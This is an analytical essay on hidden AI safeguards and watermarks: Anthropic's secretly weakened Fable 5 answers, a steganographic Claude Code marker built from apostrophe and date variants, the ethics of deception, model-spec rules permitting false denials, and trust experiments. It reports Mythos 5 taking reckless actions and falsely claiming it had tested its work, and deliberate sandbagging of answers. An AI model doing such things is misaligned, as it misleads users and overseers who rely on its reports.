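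Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. According to the changelog, the company replaced the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. Under the new description, Opus 4.8 takes over in the apps and the user learns which model answered. Programmers using the API receive a refusal with a reason and a category, and can choose to have another model answer automatically. The revised passage no longer lists the three hidden methods, so readers have to look for the original wording in blogs that quoted it.

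The revised card still states that early prototypes of the old safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic tracks such distress because it takes the possible welfare of its models seriously. It reports that the launched version did not increase apparent distress. But the prototypes are evidence that secretly limiting a model can have effects its developer did not intend. If the launched version had such effects, users who didn't know about the safeguard could not have reported that it was causing them.

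Commentators disagreed about how far the reversal repaired the damage. The blogger thezvi praised its speed and mostly considered the matter solved, but thought Anthropic could have taken more responsibility in its apology for how the mistake happened. On 11 June Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but added that it did not fully restore the trust the company had broken.

### Four apostrophes and two dates

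Claude Code altered the line in its requests that gives the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published code from version 2.1.196 that could change the line's apostrophe and the marks between the numbers. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

The code took effect only if the user had set Claude Code to send requests to a server other than Anthropic's. It then checked whether the server's address was on a list of known domains, whether the address contained a keyword linked to a Chinese AI company, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu", and whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. The two checks on the address determined the apostrophe, and the time zone determined the date format.

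| Server address | Any other time zone | Shanghai or Urumqi time |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Straight apostrophe (U+0027), 2026-06-30 | Straight apostrophe, 2026/06/30 |
| Known domain | Right single quotation mark (U+2019), 2026-06-30 | Right single quotation mark, 2026/06/30 |
| AI company keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC), 2026-06-30 | Modifier letter apostrophe, 2026/06/30 |
| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9), 2026-06-30 | Modifier letter prime, 2026/06/30 |

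The codes in brackets come from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. People can hardly tell the four characters apart in most programmers' fonts, but software can. Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight (2³) combinations, so the marker could carry three bits. The first combination in the table is identical to the ordinary line, so a request that used it looked unmarked.

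For example, a developer in Shanghai who sent requests through an address at moonshot.ai would match both lists and the time zone, so the line would contain the modifier letter prime and slashes. If a developer in Berlin used a listed reseller whose address contained none of the keywords, the line would contain a right single quotation mark and hyphens.

The list of domains included companies such as Baidu and Alibaba and many services that pass requests on to AI models. It also included "cn", so it matched every address in China's national domain. A Chinese university's server would have counted as a known domain, whatever its staff were using Claude for.

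Sending requests through another server isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic's own documentation explains how companies can do this, for instance to control spending or inspect traffic, according to the security vendor Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*. Claude Code checked these companies' addresses too, but if a bank in Frankfurt, for example, used its own server and matched neither list, the date line stayed the same.

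Three bits are far too few to identify one person among millions. The marker recorded something about a request's route and location, but the code that built this part of the prompt could also add the user's email address in plain text. Someone reading the prompt would have recognised the address at once but probably missed the apostrophe.

Like the yellow dots on DocuColor pages, the marker carried a payload with no secret key to protect it. Claude Code scrambled its two lists by altering every character with the same number, 91. A simple text search would not find the lists, but anyone who read the program could unscramble them. Once the code was public, anyone who saw a marked request could read the marker.

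### Three months in Claude Code

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with first exposing the marker. The user traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and found nothing about it in the release notes. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March". The small difference in dates remains unexplained, and Anthropic has not published a full list of affected versions.

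Shihipar said the experiment was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. The team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". It expected to remove the marker completely in the next day's release, due on 1 July. By Shihipar's account, Anthropic no longer needed the marker for the last part of the 90 days from 2 April to 1 July, so it was still risking exposure for very little benefit.

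The purpose is plausible. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI labs there gaining access through resellers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February of distilling its models. In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's AI lab of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba denied wrongdoing.

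That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Osmonbekov (2026), reporting on the accusation for Fortune, describes the alleged interactions as innocuous. If so, Anthropic would have struggled to recognise any one such account by its behaviour, and a sign that thousands of accounts were using the same kind of server could have helped. The marker was in use during the alleged campaign, but there is no public evidence that it helped Anthropic detect the campaign.

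Malwarebytes suggested another possible trigger, the US government's 12 June decision to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, but the marker was already in the software in April.

Neither discoverer thought the marker would do much against a skilled operator. Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a legitimate interest in detecting resellers but thought it could have used a documented field in the request. Openly reporting the same three facts would have given customers a chance to object or block the field. It would also have warned resellers, which is the usual argument for keeping such a measure secret. That argument is weaker here because the people best able to evade the marker were also best able to find it.

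### What is known about Anthropic's use of the marker

The evidence for the marker itself is very good. Thereallo examined a copy of Claude Code that Anthropic had digitally signed, the published code matches LegitMichel777's account, and Shihipar confirmed the experiment and its purpose.

Anthropic's servers presumably read the marker, since it could not help catch resellers otherwise. But Penligent points out that no server code or logs are public. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company recorded all three bits, how long it kept them, or whether it closed any account because of them. Customers can turn off Claude Code's documented usage reporting, but Anthropic has not said whether that setting also affected the marker. As of 7 July, according to Malwarebytes, the company had not published a detailed account of the episode.

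Some claims went well beyond the evidence. People called the marker a "backdoor", which normally means a secret way into a computer, but Penligent found no sign that it let anyone run commands, copy files or steal passwords. LegitMichel777 had argued that a company willing to hide this signal in a program with full access to a user's files could hide worse things there. That worry about trust is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what the marker did.

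### Alibaba's ban

In early July Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code for work from 10 July and to use Qoder, its own coding tool, instead. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the company had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software after an evaluation. Company insiders told Chinese media that the order also covered Anthropic's other products.

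Alibaba's ban is the clearest reaction by any organisation to the marker, but it is a poor measure of what ordinary customers thought. Alibaba's name was on the hidden list, and the company had a competing product to promote. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of large-scale distillation. Alibaba might have wanted its staff to stop using Claude Code anyway, and the discovery gave it a good reason.

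Anthropic probably lost little official business. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* notes that its terms already prohibited sales to Chinese-controlled companies, although the Financial Times reported that some of them were still getting access. The damage to Anthropic's reputation in China may have been greater. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* says the affair dominated Chinese technology media at the time. The program checked time zones, among other things, so a developer in Shanghai who had nothing to do with distillation could reasonably have felt singled out.

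### What the exposures cost

No public figures show how many customers Anthropic lost over either measure, and sales data would be hard to interpret. Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government imposed its export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic then withdrew the model. The controls ended on 30 June, the day LegitMichel777 posted about the marker. A fall in use during June could therefore reflect the withdrawal, and a rise in July could reflect the model's return.

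Other consequences are easier to see. Anthropic had to replace a safeguard within days of releasing the model, apologise for it, and accept more false positives. It also gave its opponents a useful argument. Lambert wrote that the policy had motivated fellow researchers to build open models that users could trust and control. Judging by Ball's comment about monopoly, the policy may also have hurt other advocates of AI safety measures who had no part in the decision.

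The marker drew a different complaint from Thereallo, who wrote that hiding the signal made "every other privacy claim harder to believe". Six weeks later Anthropic told users that its new text watermark contained nothing about them, but many people online still feared the company would use it to trace them. The marker may have contributed to that fear, but people had suspected hidden tracking in AI text before, as with ChatGPT's unusual spaces in 2025. No one surveyed Claude's users about whether the events of June had changed their minds.

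People also suspected Anthropic of quietly making Claude worse before Fable 5. Goldman mentions a wave of complaints earlier in 2026 about unannounced changes to Claude Code that developers said had reduced its performance. Those developers had no written statement from Anthropic to point to, but in its June policy the company wrote that it would deliberately weaken some answers without telling the user.

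In November 2026 Anthropic denied an accusation that Claude had sabotaged a customer's code. The June policy is weak evidence for the accusation, because it covered only the development of advanced language models and Anthropic had announced the policy's replacement five months earlier. Bad code also has more common causes. Anthropic acknowledged in its June system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and described a case in which Claude falsely said it had tested its work from end to end. A customer who finds broken code can't easily tell this behaviour from deliberate interference by the company.

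The summer's events affect how much weight a customer should give to the denial. It counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour that it disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard itself, though only in a long document. But it said nothing about the marker until outsiders found it, so its silence is no longer good evidence that no hidden measure exists. No one knows whether anyone would have made or believed the November accusation without those events.

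## When is it dishonest to keep a mark or a change in behaviour secret?

A developer that says nothing about a watermark can deceive users if it wants them to go on believing something false, although most philosophers would not call this lying, because a lie has to be a statement. If intent to deceive is the standard, secretly weakening an answer is harder to defend than secretly adding a mark that contains nothing about the user. Much of the disagreement about such cases is about what users could reasonably have expected.

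### Lying, deceiving and keeping someone in the dark

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of a lie has four parts. The speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie. The audience can be the general public, so a company can lie on a support page.

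To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. A person can do this without saying anything, for example by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried. An attempt to deceive is only deception if it succeeds, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

People can also deceive by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before. A developer would be paltering if it reassured customers that its watermark contained no personal data while using a separate key to trace each of them.

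Philosophers disagree about whether a person can deceive others by staying silent. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that a person can, either by keeping others from learning a truth or by letting them go on believing a falsehood. The opposing view, which the encyclopedia traces to its contributor James Mahon, is that keeping people from learning a truth makes them ignorant, not mistaken. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia has no false belief about it, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga.

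Joseph Ellin's position falls between these two. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, he counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. This is useful for hidden marks because it distinguishes users who have never thought about watermarks from users who have concluded that their text has none.

None of these definitions settles whether an act is wrong. A surprise party, for example, involves some deception, but the guest of honour rarely minds. To judge a hidden measure, it helps to ask what false belief users hold, whether knowing the truth would change their choices, and whether they could have expected the practice.

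### The developer's honesty and the model's

A company that instructs its chatbot to deny that its output is watermarked is lying to its users, even if the chatbot can't have beliefs or intentions of its own. The encyclopedia notes that people can lie to one another through machines, for example by giving false answers to a bank's cash machine.

A model can also be honest while its developer is not. The software that adds a text watermark runs after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model has no information about the mark unless someone provides it.

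The methods that Anthropic named for weakening Fable 5's answers differ in whether they can involve the model in the deception. If the software adds an instruction to keep an answer general, the model can read it and must either tell the user that it is holding back or help conceal this. A steering vector changes the calculations inside the model, which may be unable to detect the change. Both methods mislead the user equally.

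### Two kinds of secret mark

Suppose a developer secretly adds a zero-bit watermark, using one key for all customers and leaving the quality of the text unchanged. Most users simply don't know about the watermark. But a consultant who sends a client a generated report, confident that nobody can tell where it came from, has a false belief. The developer did not create that belief, but lets it continue by staying silent. Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception by omission, while a philosopher with a stricter definition of deception would call it withholding.

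How much the belief matters depends on who gets the detector. If the developer uses it only to filter its own training data, the mark makes no difference to the consultant. If the client may one day be able to run it, the consultant has good reason to want to know.

In 2023, customers in the European Union had no reason to assume that generated text carried a mark, but now they can, because the law requires one. A company that doesn't mention this kind of watermark is therefore committing a fairly minor fault, if any, but it would be lying if it said it added nothing to its customers' text.

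A secret mark is much harder to excuse when it identifies the user. A student who anonymously sent an email like Zamir's, with the student's own initials hidden in it, would believe that nothing in the email revealed who had written it. This false belief is easy to foresee, and the student would not send the email without holding it. Students may know that a chatbot company keeps logs, but they would not expect their initials to be in the message itself.

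The developer's intention is also clearer in this case. A mark meant to catch leakers works best while the leakers think their pages are unmarked, as in the story about Margaret Thatcher's cabinet papers. The developer is then relying on that false belief, not just failing to correct it.

The marker in Claude Code's requests, which carried no name, falls between the two cases. Some customers still had a specific false belief about it. Anyone who had switched off the program's documented usage reporting could reasonably conclude that the program sent no hidden signals either.

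### A weakened answer presented as full effort

If a company secretly weakens its model's answer to a user who asks for help with a training system, the user will probably believe the answer is the best the model can give. The user may spend days building on it, or wrongly conclude that a good idea doesn't work. People expect chatbots to make mistakes and to refuse some requests, but they don't expect a company to make an answer worse on purpose and present it as normal.

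This can count as deception even under a strict definition, because the developer supplies the answer that misleads the user. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic was addressing its worry about the spread of AI capabilities "by misleading their users".

A defender could reply that developers don't promise a model's best effort on every answer. They limit how long a model works on a problem and train models to avoid certain subjects, often without saying so. If users assume only that an answer is what the service provides, a weakened answer doesn't give them a false belief. The charge of deception therefore holds only if users assume more than that.

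People can adjust to a limit that applies to everyone, because it shows up in reviews, tests and daily use. When a limit switches on only for certain requests, past experience becomes a bad guide. Someone who has received good code from a model for a month has reason to trust the next piece, and using a hidden safeguard takes advantage of that trust.

### A model that denies the mark

A user who asks a chatbot whether its text is watermarked cares about the answer. If the chatbot wrongly says no, the user is left with the false belief they were trying to avoid. A user might expect the chatbot to decline to answer, but not to answer falsely.

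A model's denial that its output is watermarked may still be an honest error. The model can repeat documents written before its developer introduced the watermark, much as the first person to reply on Google's developer forum gave outdated or mistaken information about the Gemini API. The developer has less excuse if it learns of the error and doesn't correct it, and it is lying if it tells the model to deny the watermark.

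OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, used to leave more room for such a denial than many users would guess. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked a model's options, from best to worst, when a question touches on confidential information: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing the information.

In OpenAI's example, the system message (an instruction from the company that users normally don't see) includes a strictly confidential rule never to use the word "delve". When a user keeps probing and demands to know whether the model has recently seen part of that rule, the approved answer is a false "NO". If OpenAI had put a confidential note about a watermark in that message, the ranking would have placed a false denial above disclosure.

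OpenAI's reason was that a refusal can leak information. A determined person could guess a secret text one word at a time and treat each refusal as confirmation. The rule covered only information that someone had explicitly marked as confidential, and OpenAI expected it to matter very rarely in normal use. But questions about watermarks are now part of normal use, and many come from worried customers.

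The same version of the Model Spec also lets a model keep a secret without lying. The model may decline to say whether its instructions include a certain word, as long as it would also decline if they didn't. Similarly, a developer could have its model refuse to discuss undisclosed marks, whether or not there are any.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written about honesty

Under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Deliberately giving a worse response "while implying that this is the best it can do" is what the constitution calls deceptive "sandbagging". Claude need not explain why it is declining, but it should be open that it isn't helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this passage in his commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

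Under the constitution, Claude may therefore keep its reasons secret, but may not hide that it is giving less than full effort. The visible safeguard that Anthropic adopted for Fable 5 in June fits this rule, unlike the hidden one, because it notifies users that another model has answered without revealing what the classifier looks for. The definition of sandbagging also weakens the defence that an answer carries no promise about effort, because it assumes that an answer can imply full effort without stating it.

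Anthropic could argue that it broke no promise, because the constitution is about Claude's conduct and the safeguard was something the company did to Claude. On a narrow reading it would be right, and Forethought says only that the safeguard "plausibly" ran contrary to the commitment. But customers deal with the whole system. If a bank manager secretly altered an honest clerk's letters before posting them, the clerk's honesty would be of little use to the people who received them.

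On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its Model Spec with a version built around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but that overall judgement doesn't establish that the ranking of lies is unchanged.

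OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that the Model Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI has made two promises about consumer products such as ChatGPT. It will never use system messages to compromise the model's objectivity or related principles on purpose. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec also commits it to further transparency whenever it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws.

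Both promises have gaps. The first promise would not rule out a steering vector, because a steering vector is not a system message. The second covers more methods but doesn't define "significant" or specify when users must be told. Neither clearly covers a watermark, which hardly affects how a model behaves. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its API to follow these principles but does not require them to.

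Forethought suggests that developers apply their published standards equally to the model and every system built around it, or write a separate "system spec". It also proposes a pledge not to use undisclosed measures that alter answers under certain conditions. The pledge would cover a hidden safeguard like Fable 5's, but probably not a secret watermark on everyone's text, because such a watermark is applied unconditionally. A developer that wanted to reassure users about marks would have to make a separate promise about them.

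### The defence of secrecy

Central banks publish some of the security features in their banknotes so that shoppers can check them, and keep others secret for use by machines and their own experts. Commercial banks keep secret the exact rules they use to flag suspicious payments. Few people consider either practice dishonest, because it is well known that banks keep such secrets and honest customers benefit from them. A developer trying to catch fraudulent accounts can fairly claim the same freedom.

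These comparisons support secret detection much better than they support secretly giving some users worse service. A hidden security feature doesn't reduce the value of a genuine banknote, and a customer whose card is blocked finds out at the till. The banking equivalent of Fable 5's original safeguard would be a bank that secretly mishandled the payments of customers it suspected, including a few it wrongly suspected.

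A company can also defend secrecy by pointing to its terms of service. Customers who agreed that it may take technical measures to protect its service have some warning of hidden ones. Expectations do affect what counts as deception. OpenAI noted in its 2025 Model Spec that a model isn't lying when it invents statistics for a satirical article, since the user doesn't expect them to be true. But a notice changes expectations only if people read it and it is specific enough. A clause about protecting the service might prepare a customer for a suspended account, but it would hardly prepare them for a deliberately worse answer or a name hidden in a letter.

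The best argument for a hidden safeguard is that it may interfere with fewer innocent people. Suppose that in every 10,000 requests a hidden safeguard wrongly catches three and a visible one, which has to be broader, wrongly catches 30. If a secretly weakened answer costs an innocent user h minutes and an announced switch to another model costs a minutes, the hidden safeguard does less harm in total only if

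3h < 30a, or h < 10a

If the announced switch loses the user ten minutes, the weakened answer must lose them less than 100. That is plausible when the user checks the answer at once, but much less so for a training system, where a subtle fault could waste a week. The calculation also leaves out everyone who starts to doubt good answers after hearing about the safeguard.

Someone who thinks that deceiving three people is worse than openly inconveniencing 30 could accept every number in a favourable total and still not be persuaded by it.

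Forethought is also concerned about precedent. Governments have pressed social networks to hide or promote certain kinds of speech, and they could press AI companies to alter answers once those companies have the tools and the habit. This is a prediction, and nobody has shown that it has happened, but it is still a reason to judge a secret method by its likely future uses as well as its developer's purpose.

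### Sissela Bok's test of publicity

In her book *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed judging a deceptive practice by whether the people responsible could justify it openly to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. This test doesn't require them to reveal each instance. Bok thought a democracy could accept unmarked police cars, for example, because citizens can debate the practice in advance without knowing where the cars are.

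A developer that secretly uses a zero-bit watermark to filter training data is probably not being dishonest, because it could tell its customers about the mark with little embarrassment, although this raises the question of why it hasn't. Hiding an account number in ordinary customers' writing probably is dishonest, because people who want anonymity would not accept it. An order to deny that a mark exists would be even harder to defend, because a standing refusal to discuss marks would protect the secret just as well.

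The Claude Code marker is harder to judge because the result depends on how Anthropic describes it. Most people would accept that Anthropic may look for unauthorised resellers, but fewer might accept that its software checks whether a computer is set to Shanghai time and hides the result in a date. A fair test has to include the facts likely to change people's minds, such as what the measure records, whom it singles out and what may happen to them. An ordinary developer in Shanghai would also have to find the justification reasonable.

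Fable 5's safeguard went through something close to a real version of Bok's test, because Anthropic published the policy and had to defend it. Within two days, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. But Bok's test relies on the judgment of reasonable people, and the loudest critics online may not represent them. Some critics also objected to the restriction itself. The best evidence that secrecy failed the test is that Anthropic kept the restriction but gave up hiding it.

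### Announcing a secret measure without the details

A developer can announce that it uses secret measures while keeping the details to itself, as police do with unmarked cars. Anthropic could have told Claude Code's customers that requests might contain hidden signals about their route and time zone, to help the company find unauthorised resellers. Customers could then have objected or left, and resellers would still not have learned which characters to look at.

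The warning would have prompted some resellers to search for the marker. Announcing a cryptographically undetectable watermark would be much less risky for a developer, because nobody can find one without the key.

An announcement that a company may use secret measures is useful only if it rules some things out. If the company says only that it "may use undisclosed measures", it can do almost anything, and a cautious customer would have to assume the worst. Customers learn much more if the company also says that the measures never identify individuals and never change an answer, and disclosing this doesn't help anyone evade the measures.

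This approach works less well for weakened answers. A researcher who had read the relevant paragraph of Fable 5's system card would have known that any answer about training infrastructure might be weakened, and so would have been uncertain about an answer but not deceived by it. The same answer could have deceived a colleague who had not read the card.

Forethought argues that such disclosures should be prominent, not in an unfamiliar section of a long technical document. A more prominent disclosure would leave fewer people deceived, but more people would wonder whether unaltered answers had been marked or changed. A notice beside each affected answer avoids both problems, although the people the developer is trying to stop would also learn that they had been caught.

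## What do experiments show about disclosure and trust?

People usually trust someone less after that person admits using AI, and they often believe content less when it carries an AI label. Neither finding shows how marking AI output affects trust in the company that does it. No known experiment directly tests a developer's marking policy, so the evidence has to come from studies of other people and companies.

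These studies measure different kinds of trust. A reader who sees "AI-generated" under a photograph may doubt the photograph, and a client who learns that a designer used AI may doubt the designer. A subscriber who learns that a chatbot's text carries a watermark may doubt the company behind the chatbot while still thinking the text is good. Most experiments measure trust in the content or in the person who used AI, but the dispute over secret marks is mainly about trust in the AI company.

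### Admitting the use of AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all 13, disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. The university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

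Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann add that it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among those who used AI often.

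Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) looks for the reason. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. Their average trust in the director was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other half, a gap of 0.43 points (0.46 standard deviations). With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.82 points.

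The participants who knew about the ChatGPT use also thought that the director's way of working was less typical and that the director was less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann suggest that people first notice a departure from normal practice and then start to doubt the person's effort and sincerity. The experiment can't confirm that order because it measured these impressions without varying them separately.

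This explanation doesn't fit an AI company that announces a watermark. Users don't expect a chatbot's answers to come from a person, so the announcement doesn't reveal a lack of human effort. The losses of 16% to 20% are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would lose by announcing one.

The experiments do help explain why some of Claude's customers would object to a watermark. A consultant who has Claude edit a client's report can reasonably expect to lose some of the client's trust if the client finds out, and a watermark makes that more likely. Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else exposes the AI use, for example with a detector, than when people admit it themselves. Some customers said in August 2026 that they were cancelling because a mark might give them away, and the penalty they were worried about is real.

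Silence still costs nothing if nobody finds out. If admitting AI use costs a person A in trust and exposure costs E, with a chance p of exposure, then admitting is better only if

p > A / E

Ober gives no figure for how much trust falls when someone's AI use is exposed. If admitting AI use lowered trust by 16 points and being exposed lowered it by 24, a person would do better to admit it only when the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. Watermarks with a detector that clients could use would raise that chance, so they might lead more people to admit using AI.

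A developer that secretly marks its AI output faces a similar choice, but these experiments were mostly about individuals, so their figures can't be applied to a company.

### Labels on pictures and text

In an October 2023 experiment reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 3,223 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some people saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of four labels.

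An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw this label was about as convinced as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw none. A label saying the image was manipulated lowered belief about twice as much, by 0.27 standard deviations. In a second experiment that December, with 4,356 people, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people produced the largest drop, 0.34 standard deviations. The plain "AI-generated" label did not clearly change how willing people were to share the post in either experiment.

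Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a fall in belief was desirable, and the results can't show whether a label also makes people doubt an accurate image. Wittenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants thought of whoever had posted the image. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

Experiments with text have produced conflicting results. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects.

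In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*. Attributing the arguments to an AI or to a human expert made no difference to the size of this shift, even though most participants believed the attribution.

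These findings may be compatible. Readers can judge an argument about paying student athletes for themselves, but they have to take a news report largely on trust, so who wrote the report matters more. A study reported by The Debrief is harder to reconcile with the others. Among more than 400 people who read social media posts about science, an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information seem less credible. If that result holds up, a label could do harm even when it is accurate.

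The amount of detail may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed disclosure, and found that disclosure did not always lower trust. The study had only 40 participants, too few to estimate the differences precisely.

Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the effect of knowing its source by having the same reader rate it before and after learning who wrote it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) uses a related design. Participants rate four posts, one written by a person and three altered with AI, for trustworthiness and transparency. They then see the posts again and guess which ones AI altered.

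The first ratings in such a study can't be a reaction to a label, because there isn't one yet. But if people give low ratings to posts they later attribute to AI, they may have distrusted the posts because they sounded like AI, or decided they were AI because they disliked them. Telling participants the true source and asking for a second rating would avoid this problem, although some would realise that they were expected to change their minds.

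These findings apply to watermarks only when a detector or label reveals the mark to someone. Germani and Spitale describe researchers who use a model to restructure a paper's introduction and tighten its prose. Readers would not learn from a watermark-based label that the researchers had done the work and checked the facts. If readers reacted to the label as they did in the news experiments, they would trust a sound paper less. The researchers might blame the AI company for that, but no label experiment surveyed the people whose work was labeled.

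Labelling only some content might also make unlabelled content more believable, as the legislator who wrote California's amended law feared. Wittenberg and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### Companies that deny or conceal what they do

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) studied trust in a company by asking 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from an invented firm, PWXL. The firm said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In the scenario, the customer falls ill some months later, the insurer pays less than expected, and the customer learns whether the insurer really used AI to calculate the payment. Participants then rated their attitude to the company from 1 to 7.

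| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It used AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

The insurer that falsely denied using AI scored nearly one standard deviation lower than the one that truthfully denied it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasise this comparison, but it combines two things people may dislike, the lie and the use of AI. For a developer that is going to mark its text anyway, it is more useful to compare the two insurers that used AI. The one that denied it scored 0.37 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, lower than the one that admitted it, a difference only just distinguishable from chance.

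Participants also felt more betrayed by the insurer that lied (5.51 out of 7) than by the one that admitted using AI (5.06). But they were about equally unlikely to renew their policies (1.95 and 2.04). Most of them had probably already decided to leave because the insurer had used AI and paid too little. A company could therefore damage its reputation by lying without seeing any difference in its sales.

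The experiment applies more to a chatbot that falsely denies its watermark than to a developer that never mentions one, because the insurer made an explicit false statement. It also didn't vary how the truth came out, so it can't show whether a company does better by confessing than by waiting for a journalist to expose it. And a dispute over medical bills is likely to make people angrier than a harmless watermark in their text.

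In another experiment, the operators of a working chatbot actually changed it in secret. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unaltered version.

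At the end, people with the altered chatbot trusted the service about as much as the comparison groups did. But they were more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, but this is weak evidence of loyalty because Velez and colleagues paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

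This hidden instruction resembles Fable 5's original safeguard more than a watermark, since it changed what the answers said. Some users evidently noticed something wrong without knowing the cause. Users shouldn't notice a watermark that leaves prose unchanged, so any loss of trust would have to come from learning about it. The experiment measured how people reacted to the altered answers, not how they would have reacted to a news story revealing the instruction.

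What people learn about a hidden feature may matter as much as learning that it exists. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot became less persuasive when a notice made people aware that it was meant to persuade them. In the group that saw no notice, 98% already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label saying only that would have told them little. Similarly, users might respond quite differently to "this text carries a watermark" and to "this text carries a watermark so that we can find out who leaked it".

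### The experiment nobody has run

Nemecek and colleagues call the reaction to Claude's watermark the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to marking, but it had no comparison group. OpenAI's 2023 survey recorded only how ChatGPT users expected to react to a watermark.

A better test would follow, for eight weeks, people who use a chatbot for their own work. Researchers would randomly assign them to five groups, all using the same model. The watermark would carry no payload, use one key for everyone and leave the quality of the text unchanged.

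| Group | Weeks 1 to 4 | Start of week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open from the start | Marked text, with a notice on the first day | No news |
| New mark | Unmarked text | The company announces that marking begins today |
| Late admission | Secretly marked text | The company reveals the mark |
| Exposure | Secretly marked text | An outside researcher reveals the mark |
| Continued secrecy | Secretly marked text | No news until the study ends |

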